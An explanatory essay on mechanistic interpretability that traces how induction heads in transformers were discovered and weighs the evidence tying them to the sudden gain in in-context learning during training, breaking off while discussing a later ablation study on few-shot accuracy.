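# From sudden changes in training to mechanisms: induction heads, grokking and what made their discovery possible

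## What is a phase change in training, and what would explain one?

A phase change is a stretch of a neural network's training in which some measured behaviour improves much faster than before or after. Researchers also call it a phase transition or a breakthrough. Most training curves bend smoothly, so the exceptions attract attention. Two of them are linked to the best-known findings of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

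One phase change occurs in language models, which early in training abruptly get better at using earlier text to predict later text. Researchers tie this gain to components called induction heads. The other occurs in small networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Such a network can answer every sum it was trained on but fail on nearly all the others for a very long time before it learns to answer those too. This delay is called grokking, and the trained network adds using sines and cosines.

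Olsson, Elhage and colleagues had already described induction heads in an earlier paper when they reported the sudden gain in language models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). So induction heads and grokking can't both be stories in which somebody saw a strange curve, looked inside the network and then found the mechanism. To work out what the sudden change contributed, we first need to cover how networks train and what an explanation would have to contain.

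### How a network trains

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training searches for weights that make one quantity, the loss, small. Over n training examples the loss is an average:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here θ stands for all the weights, f_θ(x_i) is the network's output on example i, y_i is the right answer, and ℓ is the penalty for the mismatch between them. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. It is about 10.8 nats if the model spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, 0.69 if it gives the correct token a probability of one half, and zero if it gives the correct token a probability of one.

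The search method is gradient descent. At each step the training program works out how the loss would respond to a tiny change in every weight (the gradient, ∇L) and moves all the weights a little way downhill:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses only a small batch of examples, and most modern optimisers rescale the step separately for each weight, but the principle is the same. Many training recipes add weight decay, which also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Weights that do little to lower the loss then shrink towards zero, and among solutions that fit the data equally well, weight decay favours the one with smaller weights.

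Researchers who want to study training afterwards save copies of the network, called checkpoints, along the way. They also hold back some examples as test data. Training loss measures how well the network fits the examples it was trained on, while test loss measures how well it generalises to the held-out ones. A network that has only memorised its training examples has low training loss and high test loss. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the data in random order, and a number called the seed fixes these random choices. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights, and sometimes with different solutions, so a finding from one run is weaker than the same finding across several.

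### Inside a transformer

The networks in both cases are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position in its input. Each component reads from these vectors and adds to them, and the running total is called the residual stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes it as a shared communication channel that the other components read from and write to.

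There are two kinds of component. The first kind, attention heads, moves information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. It scores each of these positions by taking the dot product of the query with that position's key. It then converts the scores into weights that sum to one, takes the weighted average of the values, applies another linear map, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Researchers can therefore examine where a head attends separately from what it copies from there.

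Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one position at a time. They multiply the vector at that position by a matrix, apply a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (a neuron), and map the result back into the residual stream. At the end, the network converts the vector at the last position into a score for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

An MLP layer never combines information from different positions, so a transformer can use earlier text only through its attention heads. Because later layers use the output of earlier ones, two heads in different layers can together carry out a computation that neither could do alone. Researchers call such a combination a circuit, meaning a part of the network's weights and activations (the numbers it computes on a given input) that carries out one identifiable computation.

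### A backwards S

In a phase change, the loss on some task stays high or declines slowly, then drops steeply, then levels off at a low value. Plotted against training time, the loss curve looks like a backwards S. No agreed threshold separates a phase change from ordinary fast progress. Interpretability researchers have mostly identified phase changes by eye, on the grounds that a formal criterion would be brittle.

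How sudden a change looks depends on the plot, though. The window that Olsson and colleagues identified runs from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In a long run, this window takes up little of a linear axis but is as wide as any other doubling on a logarithmic one. Nor can anyone date a change more finely than the interval between two saved checkpoints.

The name comes from physics, and Olsson and colleagues tentatively compare their case to ice melting, but the match is loose. In physics, changing a control parameter such as temperature moves a system from one regime of stable behaviour to another. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a theoretical treatment of how copying heads emerge, states that a true phase transition exists only in the limit of a very large system, because in a finite one the observable quantities normally vary smoothly with the control parameter. The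 main control parameter in that theory is the amount of training data, not the time spent training.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) repeats a caution from an earlier review by Bahri and colleagues that deep learning operates far from thermodynamic equilibrium and that "phase transition" is a metaphor here for a qualitative change of regime. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, find it fruitful to treat the loss as an energy and the weights as the microscopic parts of a physical system. They grant that the loss is not an energy function in the strict sense, since it depends on the data and typically shifts with the training protocol. Zhao points out that a steep curve alone does not amount to a physical phase transition. Calling a change a phase transition is therefore no evidence that anything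 inside the network has reorganised, and finding out requires examining the network itself.

Changes inside a model need not match changes in its measured performance. Accuracy measures only whether the top-scoring answer is right, so the right answer's score can climb steadily for a long time before it overtakes the wrong ones and accuracy jumps. Conversely, a language model's loss averages over so many tokens that, as Olsson and colleagues remark, even the abrupt arrival of an ability like arithmetic would be microscopic on the loss curve. Internal changes can also come before visible ones. If a circuit needs two parts, one may form early and have no visible effect until the other forms.

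Olsson and colleagues use "the phase change" to mean the gain in behaviour and the formation of induction heads together. It is safer to use the term only for the behaviour, so that claiming the internals changed in the same window, and just as sharply, still requires evidence.

### Two things called in-context learning

The ability that improves suddenly in language models is called in-context learning, a term with two meanings. Broadly, it means using earlier text in the prompt to predict later text better, without changing the model's weights. The more popular meaning is few-shot learning, where the prompt contains several worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, followed by a new English word. This is measured by how often the model completes the pattern correctly. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, made few-shot learning famous.

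In the other sense, in-context learning is the fall in loss from early positions in a passage to late ones, without reference to particular tasks. Later tokens are easier to predict because more text precedes them. Olsson and colleagues chose this sense because it is more general, and accepted that it does not isolate any specific behaviour. Their in-context learning score is the average loss at the 500th token minus the average loss at the 50th. The score is normally negative, and a more negative score means more in-context learning, but it is simpler to quote the size without the sign. A score of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about one and a half times the probability at position 500 that it gives at position 50 (e^0.4 ≈ 1.49, taking geometric means). They acknowledge that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary, but the 500th token is near the end of a 512-token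 context, and by the 50th the language and type of document are usually clear.

Few-shot accuracy and the difference in loss between early and late tokens may move together on average, but one can change with little change in the other. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied 12 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters and ablated selected attention heads by replacing each head's output with its average. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output carries a compact encoding of the task in the prompt. Removing function vector heads badly damaged few-shot accuracy but had little effect on the loss difference. The pattern was reversed for induction heads, except in the smallest models, where removing either kind affected the loss difference no more than removing random heads did. Yin and Steinhardt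 recommend calling the loss measure "token-loss difference" to avoid confusing the two. The sudden gain that Olsson and colleagues reported is in token-loss difference, so evidence about it does not automatically apply to few-shot learning.

### What a mechanistic account contains

Philosophers of science have worked out what a mechanistic explanation requires, mostly from cases in biology. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. When a nerve signal crosses a synapse, one cell releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across the gap, bind to receptors and depolarise the next cell. The molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are the activities. The account works because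 each stage produces the next, without gaps. Machamer and colleagues call an account with a missing stage a mechanism sketch.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a simpler definition that most of the field now accepts: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for it. The phenomenon comes first in this definition because it determines which parts belong to the mechanism. In Yin and Steinhardt's result, for example, two phenomena that shared a name turned out to depend on different attention heads.

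In a transformer, the entities are attention heads, neurons and directions in the residual stream. The activities are operations such as attending, copying, adding and multiplying. The organisation is the order of the layers and which components read what others have written. A mechanistic account identifies the parts, describes what each does, and explains how together they turn the input into the behaviour.

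Fitting a curve to a phase change does not explain it. An S-shaped function with four adjustable numbers (the two plateaus, the midpoint and the steepness) might match the change almost perfectly, and might even help to predict the next one, but none of those numbers describes a part of the network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a model purely phenomenal, because it describes a system's inputs and outputs but not its internal causal structure. A correlation is not enough either. If a certain head appears in the same thousand steps in which a score improves, the head may cause the improvement, or some third change may cause both. Experimenters can help to distinguish these possibilities by intervening, which means altering or removing the head and observing what happens to the network's behaviour.

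Even a detailed account of a mechanism can be wrong. In the 1950s the physicist George Gamow suggested that proteins form directly on DNA, with amino acids fitting into holes in the double helix. James Watson proposed that the holes were in RNA instead. The proposal had entities, activities and a clear route to the finished protein. Then biologists found that ribosomal RNA, which makes up most of the cell's RNA, is very similar in species whose DNA is very different, so it could hardly supply differently shaped holes for different proteins. Such an account can make a phenomenon understandable even if it is false, which is a reason to be wary of elegant explanations of neural networks too.

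A phase change also raises two easily confused questions. How does the trained network produce the behaviour? Why did training produce that mechanism when it did, and so quickly? The Stanford Encyclopedia, following the philosopher Wesley Salmon, calls an answer to the first kind of question constitutive and an answer to the second kind etiological, meaning that it gives the causal history. Even a complete circuit diagram of the finished network might not explain at all why the change was sudden.

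### Four jobs for a sudden change

Researchers may see a jump in a curve and look for a mechanism, or have a mechanism and then notice a jump. In either case, they can use the jump in four ways.

A sudden change in training can help researchers choose what to explain. A language model improves at thousands of things at once, and a jump in one curve draws attention to an ability that might otherwise have passed for general progress. Researchers can spot the jump without knowing anything about the model's internals. The ability may still be a poor choice, because a behaviour that jumps on some test doesn't necessarily correspond to a single mechanism.

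A phase change can show researchers when in training to look for a mechanism. They compare checkpoints from before and after the change, and the components that changed in between become the candidates, a far shorter list than all the model's components. Barez and colleagues treat learning dynamics as an interpretability tool for this sort of purpose, and Olsson and colleagues liken their indirect approach to that of a neuroscientist who watches a brain develop. However, many things may change between the two checkpoints, and the part that matters may have formed before the first one.

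A phase change can test a mechanism that somebody has already proposed. If a certain circuit produces an ability, the ability should appear when the circuit forms. A stronger test is to alter the network so that the circuit forms earlier, later or never, and check whether the ability changes in the same way. If researchers proposed the mechanism because they saw the phase change, that change is poor independent evidence for it. A new prediction that holds in a different run or architecture is much stronger evidence.

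Researchers may also find a mechanism on other grounds and then use it to redescribe the jump. Machamer and colleagues note that scientific change sometimes means reconceiving the phenomenon itself, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that people discovering mechanisms revise their idea of what they were explaining as they learn how it works. Someone who has worked out a circuit from a finished network can measure each part of the circuit at earlier checkpoints. They may then find that what looked like one abrupt event was the last stage of a gradual process. In that case, the jump did not help reveal the mechanism, even if it was the reason they studied that network.

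## What is an induction head, and was it found through a drop in the loss?

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a text contains AB and later A again, the head makes B more likely. The rule holds for any A and B, including a name that never appeared in training. Quanta Magazine (2022) illustrated this with the invented name "Gigamuru". A model can't have memorised anything about that word, so it can only predict the name from the earlier text.

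Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) published the first account of these heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The team, at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, studied small transformers with attention layers but no MLP layers. Nobody would use such a model in practice, but without MLP layers its arithmetic is simple enough to follow from input to output.

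### Following "Mrs Dursley" through two layers

Both Anthropic papers use the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* as a test passage. It introduces "Mr and Mrs Dursley" and returns to "Mrs Dursley" a few sentences later. The tokenizer splits "Dursley" into three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". Suppose a two-layer model has just reached the second "Mrs" and must predict the next token.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that earlier token into the current position's residual stream. At the "D" in the first mention, the residual stream then stores, in separate sets of directions, that the current token is "D" and that the previous one was "Mrs".

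The induction head is in the second layer. At the second "Mrs", it computes a query from the current token. Its keys come from the information that the previous-token head left at each position, so the key at "D" represents the token before it, "Mrs". This key matches the query, so the head attends to "D" and copies it, which raises the score of "D" as the next token. Once "D" appears, the same steps lead to "urs" and then to "ley".

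Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition because the output of an earlier head feeds into the keys of a later one. An earlier head can also feed into a later head's queries (Q-composition) or values (V-composition), but the basic induction circuit needs only K-composition.

If the text has no earlier copy of the current token, the head mostly attends to a special token at the start. That token's value vector is close to zero, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the prediction. Induction heads can also cause errors. When the *Harry Potter* passage first mentions "Mrs Potter", a model with these heads favours "D" because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before.

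One matching token is weak evidence that the next token will repeat too. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote both papers, made this point in a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. "Bond" may have followed "James" last time, but this time the next token could easily be a comma or "said". The rule helps most with long repeats. If someone in a forum thread quotes a 30-token passage from an earlier post, a model that recognises the repeat after five tokens can easily predict the other 25.

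### Why one standard layer cannot do it

Write e(t) for the vector that represents token t when it enters the network. Leaving aside terms that depend only on position, a head in the first layer scores how much position i should attend to position j as

score(i, j) = e(t_i)ᵀ W_QK e(t_j)

where W_QK is a single matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. The score depends on the token at i and the token at j. The token before j, t_(j−1), doesn't appear anywhere in the formula. A first-layer head at the second "Mrs" therefore has no way to favour a "D" that followed "Mrs" over a "D" that followed something else. It can learn to attend a fixed distance back, but repeated phrases don't come at fixed distances.

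A previous-token head in the layer below changes this. It adds W_prev e(t_(j−1)) to the residual stream at position j, where W_prev is the matrix that describes what that head copies. The score in the second layer then gains a term:

e(t_i)ᵀ W_QK W_prev e(t_(j−1))

If the product W_QK W_prev matches each token with itself, this term is large exactly when the current token equals the token before j, which is the condition for induction. The restriction applies only to standard attention layers. A layer whose keys already combine each token with the one before it could perform induction without a second layer, and Olsson and colleagues later built such models as an experiment.

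One-layer models do copy, but crudely. Elhage and colleagues found that they work largely through skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token and the current one together raise the probability of a third, based on statistics learned in training. For example, a model may learn that an earlier "keep" followed by "in" makes "mind" more likely, and that "keep" followed by "at" makes "bay" more likely. If a single head handles both phrases, it must also make "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind" more likely, because it can link the second token to the third only through "keep". An induction head doesn't rely on learned phrases, so it avoids this error.

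Two layers can also produce induction in another way. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has heads that do this using token positions. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position, and the induction head then attends to the position right after it. This uses Q-composition and requires positional information in the residual stream, which Anthropic's small models didn't have. The term "induction head" therefore refers to a behaviour that more than one circuit can produce.

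### Reading copying from the weights

A head's query-key (QK) circuit determines where it attends, and its output-value (OV) circuit determines how attending there affects the prediction. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the weights along each path to get two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. In a one-layer model, an entry in the QK table measures how strongly one token attends to another. An entry in the OV table measures how much attending to one token raises or lowers the score of another as the next prediction.

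With about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, each table has some 2.5 billion entries. The researchers could search for the largest entries, but they also wanted a single number for judging whether a head copies, so they used eigenvalues. Multiplying a vector by a matrix usually changes the vector's direction. An eigenvector is a vector that keeps its direction or is exactly reversed, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which its length changes, with a minus sign if it is reversed.

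For an OV table, the vector is a weighted mixture of tokens. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to some mixture of tokens raises the scores of that same mixture, which is copying. A negative one means that attending to the mixture makes it less likely. Complex eigenvalues, roughly speaking, mean that attending to some tokens promotes different ones. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones, so a head with almost nothing but positive eigenvalues is unlikely to be an accident. The summary score is

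Σλ / Σ|λ|

which runs from −1 to 1. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were copying.

A head can pass this test without copying every token. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, an OV table with rows (−1, −4) and (2, 5) has eigenvalues 1 and 3, so it gets a perfect score of 1. But the −1 in the top-left corner means that attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that positive eigenvalues show copying only on average. They relied on the score because it matched what they saw when they inspected the tables by hand.

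"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" applied the same eigenvalue test to the K-composition term, where positive eigenvalues mean that a token matches information about the same token that an earlier head copied to other positions. An induction head should score high on both this term and its OV circuit.

### How the 2021 paper makes its case

In one trained two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly each second-layer head read from each first-layer head. Most heads barely interacted, but a few second-layer heads drew their keys from a single first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token.

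They then looked at the attention patterns of those second-layer heads on the *Harry Potter* paragraph, and noticed that the heads often attended to earlier copies of the next token. A single famous paragraph is thin evidence, so they also ran the model on tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, with the whole sequence repeated three times, where knowledge of English doesn't help. The heads still attended to earlier copies of the next token. All of them also scored high on both eigenvalue tests.

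The analysis risks being circular, because the researchers picked these heads for their strong K-composition and then examined the same K-composition. They answer that strong composition needn't be positive, and that the selection didn't favour heads whose OV circuits copy. That seems right to me on whether the mechanism exists, and the random-token test doesn't depend on the selection.

Elhage and colleagues later corrected the diagram that singled out the interacting heads. They explain that a bug had made their code compute something close to a detector built specifically for induction circuits, which hid other interactions. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the real circuit is more complicated than the two-step version.

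In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a replication that estimated how closely the heads match the simple circuit. He replaced each head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss survived. Exact previous-token attention preserved 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, attending only to exact single-token matches, or to the start token if there were none, preserved about 65%. Allowing matches on two tokens in a row added another 10 percentage points. The simple circuit therefore accounts for most of both heads' contributions in these models, but leaves about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

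### Heads first, or bump first?

Elhage and colleagues published their paper on 22 December 2021. On 8 March 2022, Olsson and colleagues reported the sudden gain in in-context learning, which appears as a small bump in the training loss, and wrote that they had discovered induction heads in the previous paper. Popular retellings often start with the bump, which is too late for a history of the heads. For example, an online textbook chapter, *Induction Heads*, opens its "discovery story" in 2022, with Anthropic researchers noticing something strange as they tracked models during training.

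However, publication dates don't show what happened inside the laboratory. The two papers' contributions statements help a little. In the 2021 statement, Elhage and colleagues credit Chris Olah, who led the project, with discovering induction heads, and they don't mention a bump. In the 2022 statement, Olsson and colleagues credit Olah with first discovering the "induction bump" in a two-layer model, with the idea of checking which tokens' losses changed most across it, and with making the connection to in-context learning. Catherine Olsson then did most of the research. A teaching page from the Bau Lab, a university research group, mistakenly applies the phrase about a two-layer model to the heads instead of the bump. Olah made both discoveries, but neither statement gives their dates.

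The best evidence that the bump was found before induction heads is a talk Olah gave for Stanford's CS25 course on transformers, a month or two before the team expected to publish anything. Olah opened with the sudden gain in in-context learning, calling it a mystery that the team had discovered and wanted to understand. One-layer models didn't show the jump and two-layer models did, so comparing them might give a clue. Olah worked through the weights only after that, arrived at induction heads and proposed that their formation was the jump.

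So the team knew about both before it published either. Videos released alongside the December paper also discussed the bump. But the lecture may not show how the research actually proceeded, since Olah told the audience that the mystery was there to motivate the technical material. Elhage and colleagues instead say they studied such small models because they wanted to start with the simplest possible transformers and work up, though both reasons could be true.

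Nanda's AXRP interview suggests how someone could have found induction heads without a training curve. When a passage repeats, an induction head attends the same distance back at every token of the repeat, which appears as a diagonal stripe on a plot of its attention. Nanda guessed that researchers found induction early because the stripe is so distinctive and the behaviour is so useful to a model, but Nanda joined Anthropic after the discovery and declined to speak for the history. Still, Elhage and colleagues tell readers to look for these off-diagonal lines. Nanda arrived after the discovery and had still done enough work by December 2021 to be a core contributor to their paper, which implies that the heads had been known for some time by then.

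### What the bump was good for

The published evidence for the mechanism doesn't depend on the bump in the loss, whatever Olah saw first. Every step, from the composition measurements to the random-token test, works on a single trained model, so nobody had to compare checkpoints to find the relevant heads. The bump therefore didn't guide when in training to look for them.

The bump in the loss may have helped the team choose what to explain. If the talk follows the real order of events, the bump made in-context learning in two-layer models look worth a close study, but we can't confirm this from the record. Olah compared losses before and after the bump and found that the tokens whose loss changed most were largely in repeated text, which narrowed down the behaviour. That result would suggest copying even to someone who had never heard of induction heads, and anyone who already knew about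 them would recognise it at once.

The 2021 paper had shown how induction heads work in a tiny model, but not how much they matter to in-context learning in general, or whether they do the same job in models too complicated to read from the weights. The bump was most clearly useful as a way to test this. In-context learning jumped during the bump, so Olsson and colleagues could check whether induction heads formed at the same time. They needed a definition that worked in any model, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens: it must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token, and raise that token's score. They could also now describe the bump, which had been an oddity in a loss curve, as the period when a particular circuit forms.

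It is uncertain whether the bump in the loss or the induction heads were noticed first, and the order affects how strong the test is. If the bump in the original two-layer model led Olah to the heads, their coincidence in that model is only weak evidence of a link. However, Olsson and colleagues later looked for the same coincidence in dozens of other models.

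## What ties the sudden gain in in-context learning to induction heads?

Most of the evidence comes from Olsson and colleagues, who followed 34 transformers through training. They proposed that induction heads might produce most in-context learning in large language models, partly by matching text that is similar rather than identical to the current text. Their evidence is strong for very small models and much weaker for large ones. Later experiments also showed that the answer depends heavily on the kind of in-context learning.

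### What changes between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens

Of the 34 models, 24 were small, with one to six layers. Half of these had MLP layers, and the set covered two training datasets. Another six were ordinary language models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and the last four belonged to an experiment with modified attention layers. The researchers trained each model once. They had 200 checkpoints for each small model but only 14 or 15 for each of the six larger ones.

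In models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score stayed below 0.15 nats until roughly 2.5 billion tokens of training. By about 5 billion tokens it had risen to roughly 0.4 nats, and it stayed there. For the largest models, this rise took up 1–2% of training. The score compares loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage, but the result doesn't depend on that choice. Before the change, a model's loss largely stopped falling at around the 50th token, and afterwards it kept falling well past that point.

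Olsson and colleagues gave each head a prefix-matching score to see whether induction heads appeared at the same time as the gain in in-context learning. They fed the model a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times and measured how much of the head's attention went to the token that had followed the current one in earlier repeats. Several heads' scores rose sharply in the same window as the gain. The training loss also had a bump in that window, the only part of training in which the loss's fall sped up instead of slowing down. One-layer models had no bump, never formed induction heads and never gained much in-context learning.

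An average loss doesn't show which predictions improved, so the researchers also tracked individual tokens. They picked one token from each of 10,000 passages and recorded the model's loss on it at every checkpoint, which gave them a list of 10,000 numbers per checkpoint. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which such lists vary most, to plot each training run as a path in two dimensions. The paths turned sharply during the window for the deeper models but not for the one-layer models.

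During the sudden gain in in-context learning, the model became much better at predicting "leys" at the end of a repeated "The Dursleys" in the *Harry Potter* paragraph. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", where copying favours "Dursley". The worse prediction is better evidence for induction, because almost any improvement in the model could explain the better prediction of "leys", but few would make it worse exactly where copying misleads.

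### Six arguments of unequal strength

Olsson and colleagues made six arguments and graded each one themselves. These are their grades for the claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning, with the strongest argument at the top:

| Argument | Small models without MLP layers | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing induction heads lowers the score | Strong | Medium | No data |
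| Making induction easier to learn shifts the gain | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| The heads and the gain appear together | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| The known mechanism ought to help with later tokens | Weak | Not graded | Not graded |
| Some induction heads also do more abstract matching | Not graded | Not graded | Plausibility only |
| Large models resemble small ones | Not graded | Not graded | Analogy only |

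A rating of "medium" looks too high for the evidence that the changes coincide in large models. Checkpoints for these models were saved each time the amount of training doubled, and the window spans about one doubling, so it contains about one checkpoint. Two changes could be a billion tokens apart and still seem simultaneous. The 34 models are also not fully independent, because those trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order.

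A more serious worry is that something else may cause both changes. Perhaps the transformer is learning at that point to use the output of one layer's heads in the next. That would make induction heads possible, along with many other mechanisms that need two layers, and induction heads might then get credit for gains that those other mechanisms produced.

The training schedule is another possible cause. The learning rate rose during a warm-up over the first 1.5 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues write that the phase change doesn't match any scheduled change, but in their technical notes they place it at about 1 to 3 billion tokens in the small models, which overlaps the warm-up. The warm-up can't be the whole explanation, since the one-layer models had the same schedule and showed no phase change, but it may have affected the timing.

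Strangely, the score also stays at about 0.4 nats afterwards, whether the model has two layers or 13 billion parameters. Large models predict every token better than small ones, but they gain most of that advantage within the first ten tokens. This early advantage is present at both the 50th and 500th tokens, so subtracting one loss from the other removes it. A flat score therefore doesn't mean that the mechanism stays the same. The researchers accept that their case is stronger for the phase change than for the end of training.

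### Moving the phase change

A stronger test is to change when induction heads can form and see whether in-context learning follows. In a standard one-layer transformer, the key at each position represents only the token there, so no head can look for a token that followed "Mrs". Olsson and colleagues built models with "smeared" keys, in which each head can mix in the key from the position before:

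k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Each head learns its own number α during training, and the function σ(α) = 1/(1 + e^(−α)) turns it into a fraction between 0 and 1. Near 1, the head behaves normally. Near 0, the key at "D" represents the "Mrs" before it, so a query for "Mrs" leads straight to "D". Leaving position aside, the attention score in the first layer becomes

score(i, j) = σ(α) e(t_i)ᵀ W_QK e(t_j) + (1 − σ(α)) e(t_i)ᵀ W_QK e(t_(j−1))

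The second term makes the comparison for which a standard model needs a previous-token head.

If induction heads are the main source of the gain, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper ones might do so earlier. If induction heads are only one of several large contributors, only part of the gain should come earlier, and the rest should come at the usual time. The results matched the first prediction. With smeared keys, the one-layer model developed in-context learning, which the unmodified one-layer model never did, and the two-layer model developed it earlier than its unmodified version.

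This is the best causal test across training because it changes whether and when the heads form, and the behaviour changes with them. It also helps with both rival explanations. The modified models and their unmodified twins had the same warm-up, so the schedule can't explain the difference between them. The modified one-layer model shows the gain even though it can't pass information between heads in different layers, so learning to do that can't be necessary for the gain.

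Still, smeared keys make it easier to compute anything that depends on pairs of neighbouring tokens, not just induction. The experiment also covers only one-layer and two-layer models. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large gain in in-context learning, but allow that bigger models may use other mechanisms as well.

### Removing the heads

Ablation tests whether a trained network depends on its induction heads. Olsson and colleagues carried out more than 50,000 ablations on the small models, removing one head at a time at checkpoints throughout training. They ran the model once and recorded where every head attended. Then they ran it again with one head's output set to zero, while forcing all the other heads to attend where they had before. A previous-token head helps mainly by steering the induction head's attention. Because the method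 holds that attention fixed, removing the previous-token head leaves most of its contribution in place, and the method attributes the effect to the induction head instead.

In small models without MLP layers, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing them also shifted the losses on the 10,000 tokens in roughly the opposite direction to the phase change. Ablations are easiest to interpret in these models because the heads' contributions are nearly additive.

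Removing most of the other heads *raised* the in-context learning score. Some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of the language or from earlier text. If an ablation damages the model's general knowledge, earlier text can contribute more to its predictions. This widens the gap between early and late tokens, so the score can rise even though the model has become worse.

MLP layers make ablations harder to interpret. An MLP layer might use the output of two heads but need only one of them, so removing each head separately would make both look unimportant. Removing a head can also disturb the input to later neurons, even if the head does nothing useful. In the six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one induction head changed the score in the opposite direction from removing the others, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They call the evidence from models with MLP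 layers only suggestive.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in eight small open models. Removing the strongest induction head significantly reduced in-context copying in three of them, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the whole MLP layer at the same depth did as much damage or more. Copying therefore needs more than an induction head, though this result doesn't show that the MLP layer is the source of the copying.

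The Redwood Research replication with idealised attention patterns supports the proposed circuit, but it measured the effect on the overall loss of two-layer models and so did not retest the link with in-context learning. In another comment published with the original paper, Tom Lieberum reported finding heads that met the behavioural definition of induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards.

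### Extending the claim to large models

Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their six larger models. A larger model has more heads to remove and each run takes more compute, so the total compute grows faster than model size. Their claim about large models therefore relied on the coincidence in time and the three weakest arguments.

One argument is based on how induction heads work. An induction head treats the earlier text as a set of examples, finds the closest match and copies what came next. Longer text contains more possible matches, so the head should help more with later tokens. This is a good reason to expect induction heads to contribute to in-context learning, but it doesn't show how much. In two-layer models without MLP layers, the researchers found no other mechanism likely to explain the gain. These models also have simpler copying heads, but so do one-layer models, which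 never make the large gain.

Another argument relies on heads from the 13-billion-parameter model that do more than literal copying. When the same sentence appears in English, French and German, one head attends to the word in an earlier language that means the same as the next word, even where the word order differs. Another head handles invented lines such as "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a colour or a month with a fruit or an animal. About 65% of its attention goes to earlier lines of the right type, compared with about 25% if it ignored the four types.

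Both heads also pass the test on repeated random tokens, so they are induction heads by the paper's definition. However, the translation head scores only 0.20 for copying, on a scale from −1 to 1, while a head that copies literally scores 0.89. The researchers suspect that later layers process the translation head's output further. These two heads make it plausible that induction heads do abstract work, but they can't show how much, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

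The remaining argument is that large models resemble small ones in every measurement. They show the same gain in in-context learning, the same kind of heads and the same turn in the plotted paths, so the simplest explanation is that the mechanism is also the same. But a larger model has room for many more combinations of heads, and if these form during the same period of training, they could together contribute more to the gain than induction heads do.

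*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) offers weak evidence that the two-part circuit is also present in larger models. Removing eight or nine previous-token heads from Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE cut their accuracy on an artificial induction task to zero or nearly zero. But their accuracy was only 1% to 5% before the removal, and in OLMoE, removing comparable random heads also cut it from 4.8% to 1.3%.

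### Does few-shot learning need induction heads?

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran the kind of ablation that the original study lacked. They measured few-shot accuracy, rather than the fall in loss, in two larger open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked the heads by prefix matching, replaced the output of the top 1% or 3% with its average, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from ablating random heads in the same layers.

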